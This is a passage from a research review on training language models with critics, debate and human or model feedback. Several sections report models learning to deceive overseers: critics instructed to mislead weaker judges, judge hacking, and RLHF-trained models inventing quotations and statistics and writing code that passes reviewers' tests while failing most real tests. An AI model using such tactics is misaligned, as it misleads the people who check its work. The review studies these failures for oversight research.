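Guan and Hou's results show that the method didn't get learning started with small models and noisy checks, but not what capable players would learn. The prover barely moved from its starting point, and in the one-billion-parameter experiment it was scheduled for only about 20 updates. A model that can't yet split a claim sensibly gives the estimator nothing useful to learn from. The results therefore don't establish Guan and Hou's conclusion that the game's incentives don't translate into something reinforcement learning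 can teach, and that the failure isn't merely a matter of scale.

### Is a dishonest critic acceptable?

Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that it mostly doesn't matter whether the critic is honest. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who makes the strongest possible case whatever the truth. A critic that lies still does its job, because its text is discarded and only the author's first answer is used. An author that has to withstand unfair attacks may also learn to write clearer solutions. Results in mathematics partly support this view. Accuracy rose in the concurrent experiment while critics condemned everything, and it rose in the DeepMind study when the critic was instructed to mislead the weakened judge.

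The same post nevertheless describes the critics' tricks as perhaps the study's most pressing limitation. Their lies are tolerable only as long as right answers still score higher than wrong ones, and the runs without a length limit show that this condition can fail.

A model rewarded for inventing quotations as a critic might also become more likely to invent them in other roles. In the DeepMind study, the author and critic shared weights, so discarding the critic's text doesn't undo the effect of its training on the author. Kenton and colleagues measured accuracy on mathematics, which can't reveal this problem, and didn't measure honesty elsewhere, so the size of the risk is unknown. Training the critic as a separate model would keep what it learns out of the author's weights, but would double the memory needed for weights.

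A dishonest critic is a reasonable compromise where developers can compare the judge's verdicts with known answers and stop training when the two diverge. It is much harder to justify without known answers, because nobody would notice the training signal failing. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth in such cases. This would catch tricks that work only on the weaker judge. But Liu and colleagues found that text learned by training against one judge can deceive stronger ones too, so the stronger judge's approval wouldn't be enough to show that the author had improved.

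## How does the capability gap between partners change the result?

Debate training usually puts a strong author in front of a weaker judge, whereas CAFT gives a weak author a stronger critic. These capability gaps have different effects. The gap between critic and author affects how much the critic can notice that the author missed, and whether the author can act on it. The gap between critic and judge affects whether the judge can learn anything from the critic that it wouldn't have worked out alone. The gap between peers affects how often one solves a problem that the other gets wrong. One experiment can involve several of these gaps. In the DeepMind debates, a single model played both author and critic, so the two were equal, but the judge was soon weaker than either.

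### Better advice, much the same revision

In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues changed the size of one partner while keeping the other fixed. They used 1,000 tasks from WritingBench, a collection of assignments such as stories, poems and academic reports. To compare critics, they had the same author revise the same draft twice, once with comments from a small critic and once with comments from a large one. To compare authors, they had a small and a large model revise the same draft using the same critique.

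A judge, gpt-oss-120B, rated each critique without seeing the revision, then separately rated how fully the revision followed the critique. WritingBench's evaluator scored the drafts and revisions. The table shows how much each score changed, on a 10-point scale, when a larger model replaced a smaller one.

| What changed | Rating of the critique | How fully the author followed it | Improvement over the draft |
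|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 8B → 32B, author Qwen3-4B | +0.17 | −0.17 | +0.06 |
| Critic 8B → 32B, author Qwen3-8B | +0.13 | −0.22 | +0.09 |
| Critic 8B → 32B, author Qwen3-32B | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Critic 8B → 70B, author Llama-3.2-3B | +0.32 | +0.04 | +0.13 |
| Critic 8B → 70B, author Llama-3.1-8B | +0.33 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
| Author 4B → 32B (Qwen) | same critique | +1.30 | +0.38 |
| Author 8B → 32B (Qwen) | same critique | +1.00 | +0.31 |
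| Author 3B → 70B (Llama) | same critique | +1.76 | +0.56 |
| Author 8B → 70B (Llama) | same critique | +1.09 | +0.32 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that a critique's usefulness depends on who acts on it. Larger critics earned better ratings every time, but on average the author models did not follow their comments more fully, and the revisions improved by only 0.09 points more than with smaller critics. Larger author models gained an extra 0.39 points from the same critique.

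The evidence for using larger authors is stronger than the evidence against using larger critics. The larger critics' ratings were at most 0.33 higher, so they weren't much better critics, and revisions still improved slightly more with them in all five comparisons. A difference of 0.09 becomes 0.9 on the 100-point scale used for the paper's main results, which is more than some of the differences the paper relies on there. The comparison of authors also has a weakness, because a larger model might have improved the draft just as much without a critique.

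One pair of critiques shows how an author can fail to carry out good advice. The task was to revise a martial-arts story so that calligraphy shaped its characters, conflict and themes. The smaller critic, Qwen3-8B, suggested adding a former rival, linking calligraphy to freedom and ending with the journey's effect on society. The author, another copy of Qwen3-8B, did most of this. The larger critic, Qwen3-32B, suggested reworking the symbolism, the antagonist's motives, the rival's story, the climax, the ending and the dialogue so that they fitted together. The judge rated this critique higher, at 9.00 against 8.33, but the author used only isolated symbols and one subtler exchange of dialogue, and never connected the rival to the climax. The author scored 8.75 for following the smaller critic's advice and 3.50 for following the larger critic's.

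Kim and colleagues call it a reachability gap when the critic requests changes the author can't make. Sometimes the author lacks information rather than skill. For a report on quantum computing, the larger critic asked for named recent studies, and the author added poorly supported citations.

The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the problem, so the cases don't show how common it is. A low score for following advice isn't always a bad sign, because an author that carries out half of an ambitious plan may improve more than one that completes a modest plan. Across all the tasks, Qwen3-8B followed the larger critic less fully than the smaller one but improved slightly more.

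### Rewarding advice that the author can use

The paper's remedy is a reward called TAIScore, short for Targeted Actionable Improvement Score. A judge reads the task, draft, critique and revision together and checks four things:

1. whether the critique is accurate, specific, important and practical
2. whether the author followed it
3. whether the revision is better on the point at issue
4. whether the critique and revision stay true to the task

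The judge scores each of these and then gives an overall score from 1 to 10. Only the overall score is used as the reward. The critic, Qwen3-8B, writes four critiques of each draft, and the author revises the draft once with each critique. GRPO then makes the critiques with the highest scores more likely.

A critic rewarded only for better revisions gets credit even when the author improves the draft without using its advice. TAIScore is meant to withhold that credit. The difference may be modest in practice, because an author that would have improved the draft anyway tends to do so with all four critiques, so much of the undeserved credit cancels out within the group.

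Before training the author model, Kim and colleagues had it revise the same drafts with different kinds of advice. The drafts averaged 72.33 out of 100.

| Advice given to the author | Gain over the draft |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the draft | +0.97 |
| The same general advice for every draft | +1.01 |
| TAIScore critic's critique of a different draft | +0.55 |
| Critique from the untrained gpt-oss-120B | +1.49 |
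| Critique from a critic rewarded for its critiques' ratings | +1.90 |
| Critique from a critic rewarded for better revisions | +2.11 |
| TAIScore critic's critique of this draft | +2.78 |

About a third of the 2.78-point gain comes from the second attempt, and the critique adds the other 1.81 points. By the same calculation, the untrained 120B critic adds only 0.52. A critique of a different draft was slightly worse than no critique, so the benefit depends on the content of the comments about the draft, not on their style or length.

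To improve the author's first answers, the researchers then trained it with DPO on 6,000 preference pairs, each consisting of a draft and a revision that the judge preferred without seeing the critique. The score for its unaided answers rose from 72.33 to 75.96 with the TAIScore critic, 75.41 with the 120B critic, and 75.63 with the critic rewarded for better revisions.

The lead of 0.55 points over a critic 15 times larger is small. It is several times the standard deviation across three sets of answers from the same trained model (0.12 to 0.14), but those sets don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. The lead was 1.29 points when the researchers scored the revisions instead of the trained models' answers. It may have shrunk because the pairs included only revisions that the judge preferred to the draft, which removed many of the weaker critic's failures. Human readers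 saw a clearer difference. Three students compared answers to 50 tasks, and the majority preferred the model trained with the TAIScore critic on 35 tasks and the one trained with the 120B critic on seven.

This comparison mixes the effects of size and training, because the 8B critic had been trained for the role and the 120B critic hadn't. In a cleaner test, Kim and colleagues trained three 8B critics in the same way, each to help a different author, and then used each one to train Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B scored 75.96 with the critic fitted to it, 75.08 with the one fitted to Qwen3-4B, and 74.62 with the one fitted to Llama-3.2-3B. Fitting the critic to a different author therefore lowered the score by 0.88 to 1.34 points, to below the score with the untrained 120B critic. However, both of the other authors were smaller than Qwen3-8B, so the critics fitted to them may have learned to give feedback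 that demanded too little. The paper includes no critic fitted to a stronger author, the case in which one would expect feedback too difficult for Qwen3-8B to act on.

Training the critic and author in turn for three rounds raised the score to 76.72. The extra 0.76 points could come from the updated critic or from the author writing new drafts each round, since no experiment used new drafts with a fixed critic.

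### Critics weaker than the author

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, argue that a critic can help with a problem it can't solve, because pointing out a missing condition or a special case that needs checking may be enough. They had Qwen3-1.7B criticise Qwen3-8B's answers to 60 AIME problems. On its own, Qwen3-1.7B solved 40.0% of the problems and Qwen3-8B solved 71.7%. Qwen3-8B's score rose to 75.0% after revision, but that is a gain of only two problems, and there was no control in which Qwen3-8B revised without a critique.

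Their tests of bad critiques suggest how much that control matters. Phi-4 wrote and revised the answers, using critiques from a model about a quarter of its size. It had 16 attempts at each task, and a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, Phi-4 solved 77.8% of tasks without revising and 90.8% with critiques. The researchers then took critiques that had led Phi-4 to spoil a right answer and reused them for all 16 attempts. Phi-4 still solved 88.0%, so most of the gain probably came from looking at the answer again. On GPQA, it solved 83.8% without revising, 90.4% with critiques and 83.3% with the harmful ones, which removed the entire gain.

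Jin and colleagues trained only on critiques that were relevant and led to a correct revision. The author model, given only the question, learned to match the probabilities it produced at each token of its original answer when it could also read the critique. Its average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 held-out GPQA questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The method relied heavily on checks against the right answers, so these results don't show that a weak critic can improve a strong author without such checks.

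A critic can also be too weak. *Prompt Codebooks* (2026) uses a critic to improve a model's instructions without changing the model's weights. Replacing an 8B critic with a 3B one lowered the average score by 9.52 points, more than twice the loss from freezing the 8B critic.

A stronger author does not always gain more from critique. In *Opera* (2026), a critic comments on the work of coding agents during long tasks. The comments led stronger agents to finish more tasks that they would otherwise have failed, but also to fail more tasks that they would otherwise have finished. Weaker agents' results changed less, possibly because they acted on fewer comments. A strong author also starts with more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix, so it may gain less than a weak author even if it is better at fixing mistakes.

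### When a critic helps a weaker judge

A critic that knows more than the judge helps only if the judge can use that knowledge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe experiments on this point in *When does debate help a weak judge?* and report them in full in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model wrote and defended an answer, the same model acted as a critic that could agree or disagree, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was right. In the baseline, called consultancy, the strong model defended its answer without a critic.

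The measure is macro-F1, shown here on a scale from 0 to 100. It averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 70% of the answers are right, a judge that accepts everything is 70% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 41 because it never identifies a wrong answer.

| Strong model and judge | Problems each solves alone | Judge, seeing only the answer | Critic | Gain over consultancy | Judge checks, without → with critic |
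|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 74%, 65% | 66 | 86 | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 63%, 13% | 74 | 90 | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (logic) | 61%, 29% | 62 | 74 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 68%, 59% | 79 | 73 | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 65%, 52% | 73 | 74 | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

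*The code problems come from CodeContests+ and the logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The scores for the judge seeing only the answer and for the critic follow from the paper's error counts.*

The critic made a large difference in the three pairings where it was 12 to 20 points better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. It made almost no difference in the other two, where it was no more than about a point better. Overall skill doesn't explain the split. Qwen3.5-122B and gpt-oss-120B each solved about nine percentage points more problems than their judges, yet the gains were 14.0 and 1.4, respectively.

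The critic helped mostly by getting Qwen3.5-35B to reject more wrong answers. The paper's error counts imply that the model's acceptance of wrong answers fell from about 61% to 33% with the critic, while its acceptance of right answers stayed at about 95%. If its verdicts were used as the reward, a right answer would earn on average 0.62 more than a wrong one with the critic, compared with 0.34 more without it. Having a second copy of the strong model defend its own answer gave Qwen3.5-35B no clear benefit and made Qwen3-4B's verdicts worse.

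### Checking or summarising

The other condition is that the judge checks what the critic says. Claude Opus reviewed samples of the judges' correct verdicts for signs of independent work, such as tracing a program with a new input. In the three successful pairings, the judges worked independently in nearly all the sampled verdicts, whether or not there was a critic. The other two judges checked less when a critic was present and more often just summarised the arguments.

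The problem "Construct a tree" shows a judge checking a critic's claim. The task is to arrange n points as a tree so that the sizes of the branches starting at each point add up to s. The author's program rejected s only if it was smaller than n. But the branch starting at the root contains all n points, and each of the other n − 1 points starts a branch of at least one, so the total can't be less than 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge retraced the problem's examples and one trivial case, then accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the higher minimum, the judge worked it out for itself and tried n = 3 and s = 3. The program built a tree even though the smallest possible total for three points is 5, so the judge correctly rejected it.

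In "Blocked Points", the judge, gpt-oss-20B, accepted an incorrect program with 99% confidence without checking it. The author's program sets m to 1, doubles it while it is smaller than n, and prints 4m. The critic correctly objected that the program fails for n = 0, where the right answer is 1, but wrongly said that it prints 0. It prints 4, because m stays at 1. The judge produced a table that looked like a verification, and wrote in one row that the program has a special rule for n = 0 and prints 1. The program has no such rule, which the judge could have found by following three lines of code.

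The two unsuccessful pairings met neither condition, so they can't show whether missing just one would also make a pairing unsuccessful. In a further experiment, the researchers kept the Qwen3.5-122B debates and changed only the judge, replacing the 35B model with a copy of the 122B model. The critic's benefit shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the consultancy score rose from 69.2 to 80.5, while the score with a critic barely changed, from 83.3 to 83.7. A weaker judge benefits more from a critic, but the size of that benefit is a poor measure of how good the final verdicts are.

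The original instructions also exaggerated the benefit of the critic. They told the judge to distrust the author's defence and construct its own tests, which sometimes led it to invent faults. In one debate, the author and critic rightly agreed that a program worked, but the judge rejected it for an error that an earlier line prevented. Simpler instructions improved the 35B judge's performance without a critic, and the gain from adding one fell to 7.3 points. With the stronger judge as well, the gain fell to 1.9 points, which could be due to chance.

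Elasky and colleagues describe the outcome as a capability threshold the judge has to pass. If so, the relevant capability is something other than solving the problem, since Gemini 3 Flash solved only 13% of the logic puzzles itself. They caution that five pairings can't establish a general rule. They also measured verdicts but didn't train an author on them. In the successful pairings, replies after the critic's opening changed at most 6% of verdicts, but an extra reply helped the weakened judge in the DeepMind training runs.

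### Unequal peers

Peers have no fixed critic or judge, so what matters is which of them is stronger on each question. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) analyses a method in which a model learns from a peer's solution only if all of its own attempts fail and at least one of the peer's succeeds. With two models making K attempts each, the chance of this is

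(1 − p)ᴷ × [1 − (1 − q)ᴷ]

where p is the learner's chance of success on each attempt and q is the peer's. With four attempts, a learner at 0.1 and a peer at 0.6, the chance is 64%. With the roles reversed, it is 0.9%. Nearly all the help goes to whichever model is weaker on that question, and a wider gap provides more of it.

A model that is weaker overall can still be stronger on some questions, which is how Zhang and colleagues' 4B model could learn from its 1.7B peer once the method corrected for the two models' difference in skill. Mishra and colleagues trained pairs that were too closely matched to provide evidence about wide gaps.

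When peers share only their votes, the size of the gap has no direct effect. In the derivation by Yang and colleagues, the average push a model receives towards the right answer is the product of two factors. One reflects how much the model's own answers vary, and the other is 2V − 1, where V is the chance that most of the peer's answers are right. If the peer gives three answers and each has an 80% chance of being right, V is 0.896 and the second factor is +0.79. At 60% the factor is +0.30, and at 40% it is −0.30. The factor rises with the peer's accuracy but is negative below 50%, so a peer in that range pushes the learner towards the wrong answer even if it is more accurate than the learner.

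A peer that gets a problem wrong can still be useful if it passes on something other than its answer. In *Learning from Unverified Peers via Shared Residual Distillation* (2026), Qwen3-4B learned from token-by-token guidance based on two peers' solutions. Its average accuracy on three years of AIME problems rose from 19.07% to 40.83% after training on problems that only one peer got right, and to 43.43% after training on problems that both got wrong. The problems both peers got wrong were probably harder, which may have made them better practice, so the higher score doesn't show that wrong peers are better.

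### Is a moderate gap best?

None of these experiments varied the skill gap between partners in small steps and found the best result in the middle, so they don't show that a moderate gap is best. It could still be, because a critic no better than the author may have little to add, and one that is far better may ask for changes the author can't make.

Results from CAFT suggest that the form of the help matters more than the size of the capability gap. On WebShop, the smallest author model improved when it learned from Gemma 4 31B's critiques and corrections, but became much worse when it imitated Gemma's complete runs, even though the gap was the same in both cases. It could learn from a short comment on its own mistake but not from a whole strategy developed by a much stronger model.

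A critic's advantage over the judge is likewise useful when the critic can use it to make a claim the judge can check, such as what a program prints for n = 0. If the critic's case depends on a long argument the judge can't follow, the advantage helps little and may make it easier for the critic to mislead the judge. Peer prediction avoids this problem by having the weaker model only estimate probabilities. Qiu and colleagues found that resistance to deception under this method grew as the capability gap widened.

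A moderate gap may still be sensible for a critic that hasn't been trained with its author, since nothing stops it from asking for too much. But in the WritingBench comparisons, larger untrained critics led to slightly better revisions than smaller ones. Kim and colleagues trained only 8B critics with their authors. If a 120B critic with the same training did even better, the untrained 120B critic would have done poorly because of what it asked for, rather than how much it knew.

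## What do models learn from critiques written or checked by people?

A reviewer who chooses between two answers provides at most one bit of information, and a score from 1 to 8 provides at most three. A sentence such as "the summary leaves out why she quit her job" can provide much more. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that a correct but repetitive answer and a concise one full of typos might both score 0.8, although they need different fixes.

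### Training on revisions that follow a comment

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, developed an early way to train on such sentences. An early GPT-3 model summarised Reddit posts, and paid annotators described the most important fault in each summary in their own words. Training then had three steps:

1. The model read the comment and wrote five revisions of the summary.
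2. The same model estimated how likely each revision was to have followed the comment, and a program kept the one with the highest estimate.
3. A GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters trained to write the chosen revision when given only the post.

Human readers then compared the trained model's summaries of new posts with summaries written by people. The model won 31.3% of the comparisons after training on 5,000 revisions, 28.9% after training on 5,000 summaries written by the annotators, and 27.3% after training on the uncorrected drafts. The 2.4-point lead of revisions over annotators' summaries is only about one standard error, so a comment on a draft was probably about as useful for training as a complete summary.

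The annotators had also chosen between pairs of summaries, and Scheurer and colleagues trained a separate scoring model on those choices. When they used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from the revision-trained model, the win rate rose to 50.8%, about even with human-written summaries. Models therefore seem to learn partly different things from comments and from choices. However, this method requires generating 64 candidates for every summary.

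Readers preferred a revision to the draft 59.4% of the time when the model had seen no comment, and 63.9% when it had. About two-thirds of the advantage over an even split therefore came from making a second attempt, and the rest from the comment. Picking the best of five revisions raised the figure to 69.1%, but even these fixed the fault named in the comment only 57.4% of the time. In a separate test, the longest revision beat a randomly picked one 65% of the time, compared with 56% for the model's own choice. Readers may have liked length for its own sake, or longer summaries may have covered more of the post.

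### Training on the words without a score

Luo and colleagues skip the revision. They put the comment in front of the question and train the author to reproduce the answer that received it, whether the answer was good or bad. When the author is used later, the prompt begins with a favourable comment, and the author writes an answer that would deserve it. If training works perfectly, the author's probabilities become

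π(answer | question, comment) ∝ π₀(answer | question) × P(comment | question, answer)

where π₀ is the model before training. Suppose the model solves a problem 40% of the time, and the reviewer writes "correct and clear" about 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. With that comment in the prompt, the chance of a right answer should be 0.36/(0.36 + 0.06), or 86%.

Qwen2.5-7B has to work out which answer would earn the praise while it is still writing, and the first stage of training raised its average accuracy on five mathematics tests only from 27.0% to 28.8%. In the second stage, the model answered new questions with a favourable comment in the prompt, received a new comment on each answer, and trained on the new pairs of answers and comments. When an answer drew a complaint instead of praise, the model learned what kind of answer deserves that complaint. This stage raised accuracy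 to 38.7%, compared with 38.4% for GRPO using scores from the same reviewer.

Written comments worked about as well as scores, but no better. Mathematics may be a poor test of whether comments have an advantage, because a score leaves out little when the main question is whether the answer is right. The method also relied on more than comments, since in the first stage a program used known answers to pick one right and one wrong response to each problem, and scores determined which comments counted as favourable.

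The reviewer was GPT-5-nano, which wrote one comment in the style of a casual user and one in the style of a professional. In a smaller test, the casual comments led to 32.8% accuracy and the professional ones to 35.3%. The small difference is encouraging for developers who have many casual user comments and few expert reviews. But GPT-5-nano still bases its casual comments on its own reading of the mathematics, whereas a real user may praise a wrong answer.

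The author model learned to respond to the comments. On MATH500, it scored 68.5% when the prompt contained strong praise and 17.1% when it contained harsh criticism. But when the favourable comments included praise for brevity, the model wrote shorter answers, received more praise for brevity and shortened them again, until training became unstable. Removing comments about length fixed the instability.

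### Experts who correct a draft

In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model drafts a 200-to-400-word video caption that includes the camera work. A human expert with experience in film, motion design or game capture writes what is wrong or missing and how to fix it. The model then rewrites the caption, and the expert amends the critique until the caption is right, so a vague critique fails immediately. A second expert checks the result. The first expert earns a bonus for work without errors, and the second earns one for valid corrections.

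The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B to write captions, tell corrected captions from drafts, and write critiques, using about 15,000 sets of a draft, a critique and a corrected caption. Caption and critique scores measure how closely the wording matches an expert-approved text, on a scale from 0 to 100. The model's caption score was 12.0 when it learned only to imitate the corrected captions and 18.2 when it learned all three tasks.

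To find out which qualities of a critique matter, Cen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro damage the experts' critiques in one way at a time. They also tried Gemini's own critiques.

| Critiques used in training | Caption score | Corrected caption identified | Critique score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, without seeing the video | 10.9 | 44.5% | 21.1 |
| Gemini, with the video | 12.7 | 62.0% | 26.2 |
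| Experts', with false statements added | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |
| Experts', with a correction left out | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| Experts', with faults named but not fixed | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| Experts', before the second check | 14.8 | 73.1% | 35.7 |
| Experts', after the second check | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |

False statements did the most damage on all three measures. Leaving out the fix did the least damage, but it still removed most of the gain in caption quality over imitation alone. The second check improved the first two measures more than replacing Gemini's critiques with unchecked human ones did. Part of the experts' lead over Gemini comes from the test, since the reference texts came from the same team of experts and followed the same rules. Accuracy at identifying corrected captions depends less on matching the experts' wording, and the experts still lead by 28 points on that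 measure.

The experts were the top 3% of more than 600 applicants. They passed six rounds of exams and then had a month of paid training. Ordinary annotators could easily make the kinds of mistakes found in the damaged critiques.

### A model that reviews code for people

A model can also write the critique and leave a person to decide what to do with it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to help OpenAI's contractors find errors in code written by ChatGPT.

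To train CriticGPT, contractors edited ChatGPT's code to insert a subtle bug. They described the bug and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the damaged code. The researchers trained a scoring model to predict these ratings, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that scored higher. The critiques were much easier to rate when the contractors knew where the bug was. When the researchers left out the inserted bugs, raters agreed less often and the resulting critics were much worse.

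The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Even so, CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did. On code with naturally occurring errors, other contractors preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The human reviews tended to be shorter, and some reviewers didn't know the software libraries involved.

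CriticGPT invented faults and raised trivial ones much more often than people did. A search at answering time compared 28 possible critiques and added a bonus for each passage a critique flagged. A larger bonus caught more bugs but also produced more false alarms.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote much more complete reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented faults, though still more than reviews written without help. At a given level of thoroughness, contractors using CriticGPT made fewer false claims than the model alone did at any setting.

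McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem seriously lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors rated only 6% of the answers first rated flawless that poorly. CriticGPT probably found many real errors, but the comparison may exaggerate its help because the 24% covers only answers it flagged. Its critiques could also have persuaded some contractors that good answers were bad.

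McAleese and colleagues considered it too expensive to train a new author model on the assisted reviews, so the study left out the step that matters most for training. They assume that catching more bugs would produce a better author model, but warn that a critic's consistent biases could enter the training data along with its corrections.

### When approval and correctness come apart

Reviewers need help partly because training models on their approval may make errors harder to see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a reward that imitates people's judgments. One model, built on Llama-2-7B, answered two-choice questions about long stories and argued for its choice. Another, Deepseek-Coder-7B, wrote programs.

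Asking a person about every answer would have been too expensive, so the researchers used substitutes. For the stories, the reward came from a model trained either on verdicts about similar questions or on general preferences from the chat site Chatbot Arena. For programs, the reward depended on whether the code passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests. New human reviewers then judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

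| Task and source of the reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, similar questions | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The author models' accuracy barely changed, but people approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, reviewers ended up less accurate than a coin toss. The trained models invented convincing quotations and statistics, and their arguments for wrong answers no longer contradicted themselves. Their programs became harder to read while passing the tests that reviewers wrote. One program passed every test its reviewer tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem failed the reviewer's first test but passed 58.3% of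 the full set. Reviewers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they hadn't become careless.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the training code. The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of questions couldn't be answered from what remained, and the reward model never saw the story. The author model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly and a strong incentive to sound convincing. Chandna and colleagues reran the version of the experiment that used general preferences, but gave both models the full story, switched to Llama 3.1 and let the author model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had stayed at about 50%.

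In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team argues that the limits were realistic, since many developers can't afford to train on long texts and a busy reviewer can't check a whole article. But the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and didn't mention the missing text.

The rerun greatly weakens the story results as evidence about ordinary RLHF. It covered only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study, so it doesn't overturn the finding that people approved more wrong answers from these particular models. The programming result holds up better. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense programs, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

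### A second source of persuasion?

A critic could help a reviewer reject convincing errors, or it could mislead the reviewer with a convincing but wrong critique. A direct test would be to train one author model on approval from unassisted people and another on approval from people with a critic, then compare how often each model's errors pass review. None of these studies does that. Kenton and colleagues came closest in their debate experiments, where a critic delayed judge hacking, but their judge was a model.

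The most useful evidence on human reviewers comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). The team at Google DeepMind built an assistant that checks sentences from Gemini's answers by searching the web, selecting quotations, reasoning about them and giving a verdict. Different groups of raters saw different parts of its output, and the main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was low.

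Raters who saw only the search results and quotations were right 79.3% of the time when the assistant's verdict was right, up from 71.3% without help. When its verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, up from 61.5%. Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict were right about 85% of the time when the assistant was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Showing raters two opposing arguments avoided that harm but provided no benefit.

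In a later round, after raters had gained practice, the quotations no longer helped, and the full output with its verdict and confidence made raters less accurate overall. A developer who tests an assistant on new raters could therefore keep using it after it has started making them less accurate.

People seem especially likely to abandon a correct answer when several models agree on a wrong one. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI advisers abandoned a correct answer 1.7% of the time on average, but more than 10% of the time when the advisers agreed on a wrong answer. A human reviewer could be misled in the same way when an author model and its critic share a mistake.

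Hearing two opposed advisers is safer than relying on one biased adviser, but judges still make mistakes. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes an experiment in which people played every role. Judges who couldn't read a story reached about 84% accuracy after hearing two debaters, roughly 10 points more than after questioning one adviser who argued for an assigned answer. Even after months of practice, judges were confidently wrong on 6% to 7% of questions.

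Assistance that sometimes misleads reviewers can still be worthwhile. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking whether court cases met the legal requirements for a ruling against a party that hadn't responded. Some reviewers accepted incorrect recommendations on points that unassisted people got right, but correct recommendations prevented more errors than the incorrect ones caused. This net benefit depends on the assistant usually being right and not having learned to exploit its reviewers, and neither is certain for a critic trained on reviewers' approval.

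### What people and critics each miss

Expert review is slow. At 50 minutes each, 5,000 code reviews would take one person more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Scheurer and colleagues spent $40,000 on their data and human evaluations, even though commenting on their short summaries took no special expertise. A model critic can comment on every answer at little extra cost, so developers need to decide where human time adds most.

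Jain and colleagues sent people only the sentences on which the model was unsure. The gain in overall accuracy from doing this is

(share sent to people) × (people's accuracy − model's accuracy on that share)

The model was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, and majority votes among people were right on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the model was uncertain, people were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Using people's answers for those sentences therefore adds 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 points, for a total of 89.3%. The total rose to 91.3% when people had the quotations to help them, although some of these raters had also had more practice. The method can't catch the model's confident errors, since no person sees them.

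Models have an advantage over people in breadth. In *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), four of the paper's authors rated critiques of planned behavioural experiments for importance and validity, with the best critiques earning a 3. Human critiques averaged 1.53 and model critiques 2.31, or 2.44 when the model first simulated the experiment. Having authors as raters makes the result less independent. But breadth doesn't make a model a reliable judge. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) concludes that current models can usefully comment on scientific manuscripts under human oversight, but shouldn't score papers, screen them or check their figures.

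Having people check a critic's comments mainly removes false ones. Contractors working with CriticGPT often deleted its comments but less often added their own. *Counsel* (2026), a collection of human verdicts on model critiques, has this limit by design. To save time, annotators read only agent runs in which a model had flagged at least one error, so the data cover false alarms much better than missed errors. A critic trained on such data could learn to raise fewer false alarms without learning to find the errors it misses. The bugs that OpenAI's contractors inserted avoid this problem because their locations are known, but they were harder to spot and more severe on average than the errors reviewers had already caught in ChatGPT's code.

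## What should a model learn when human reviewers disagree?

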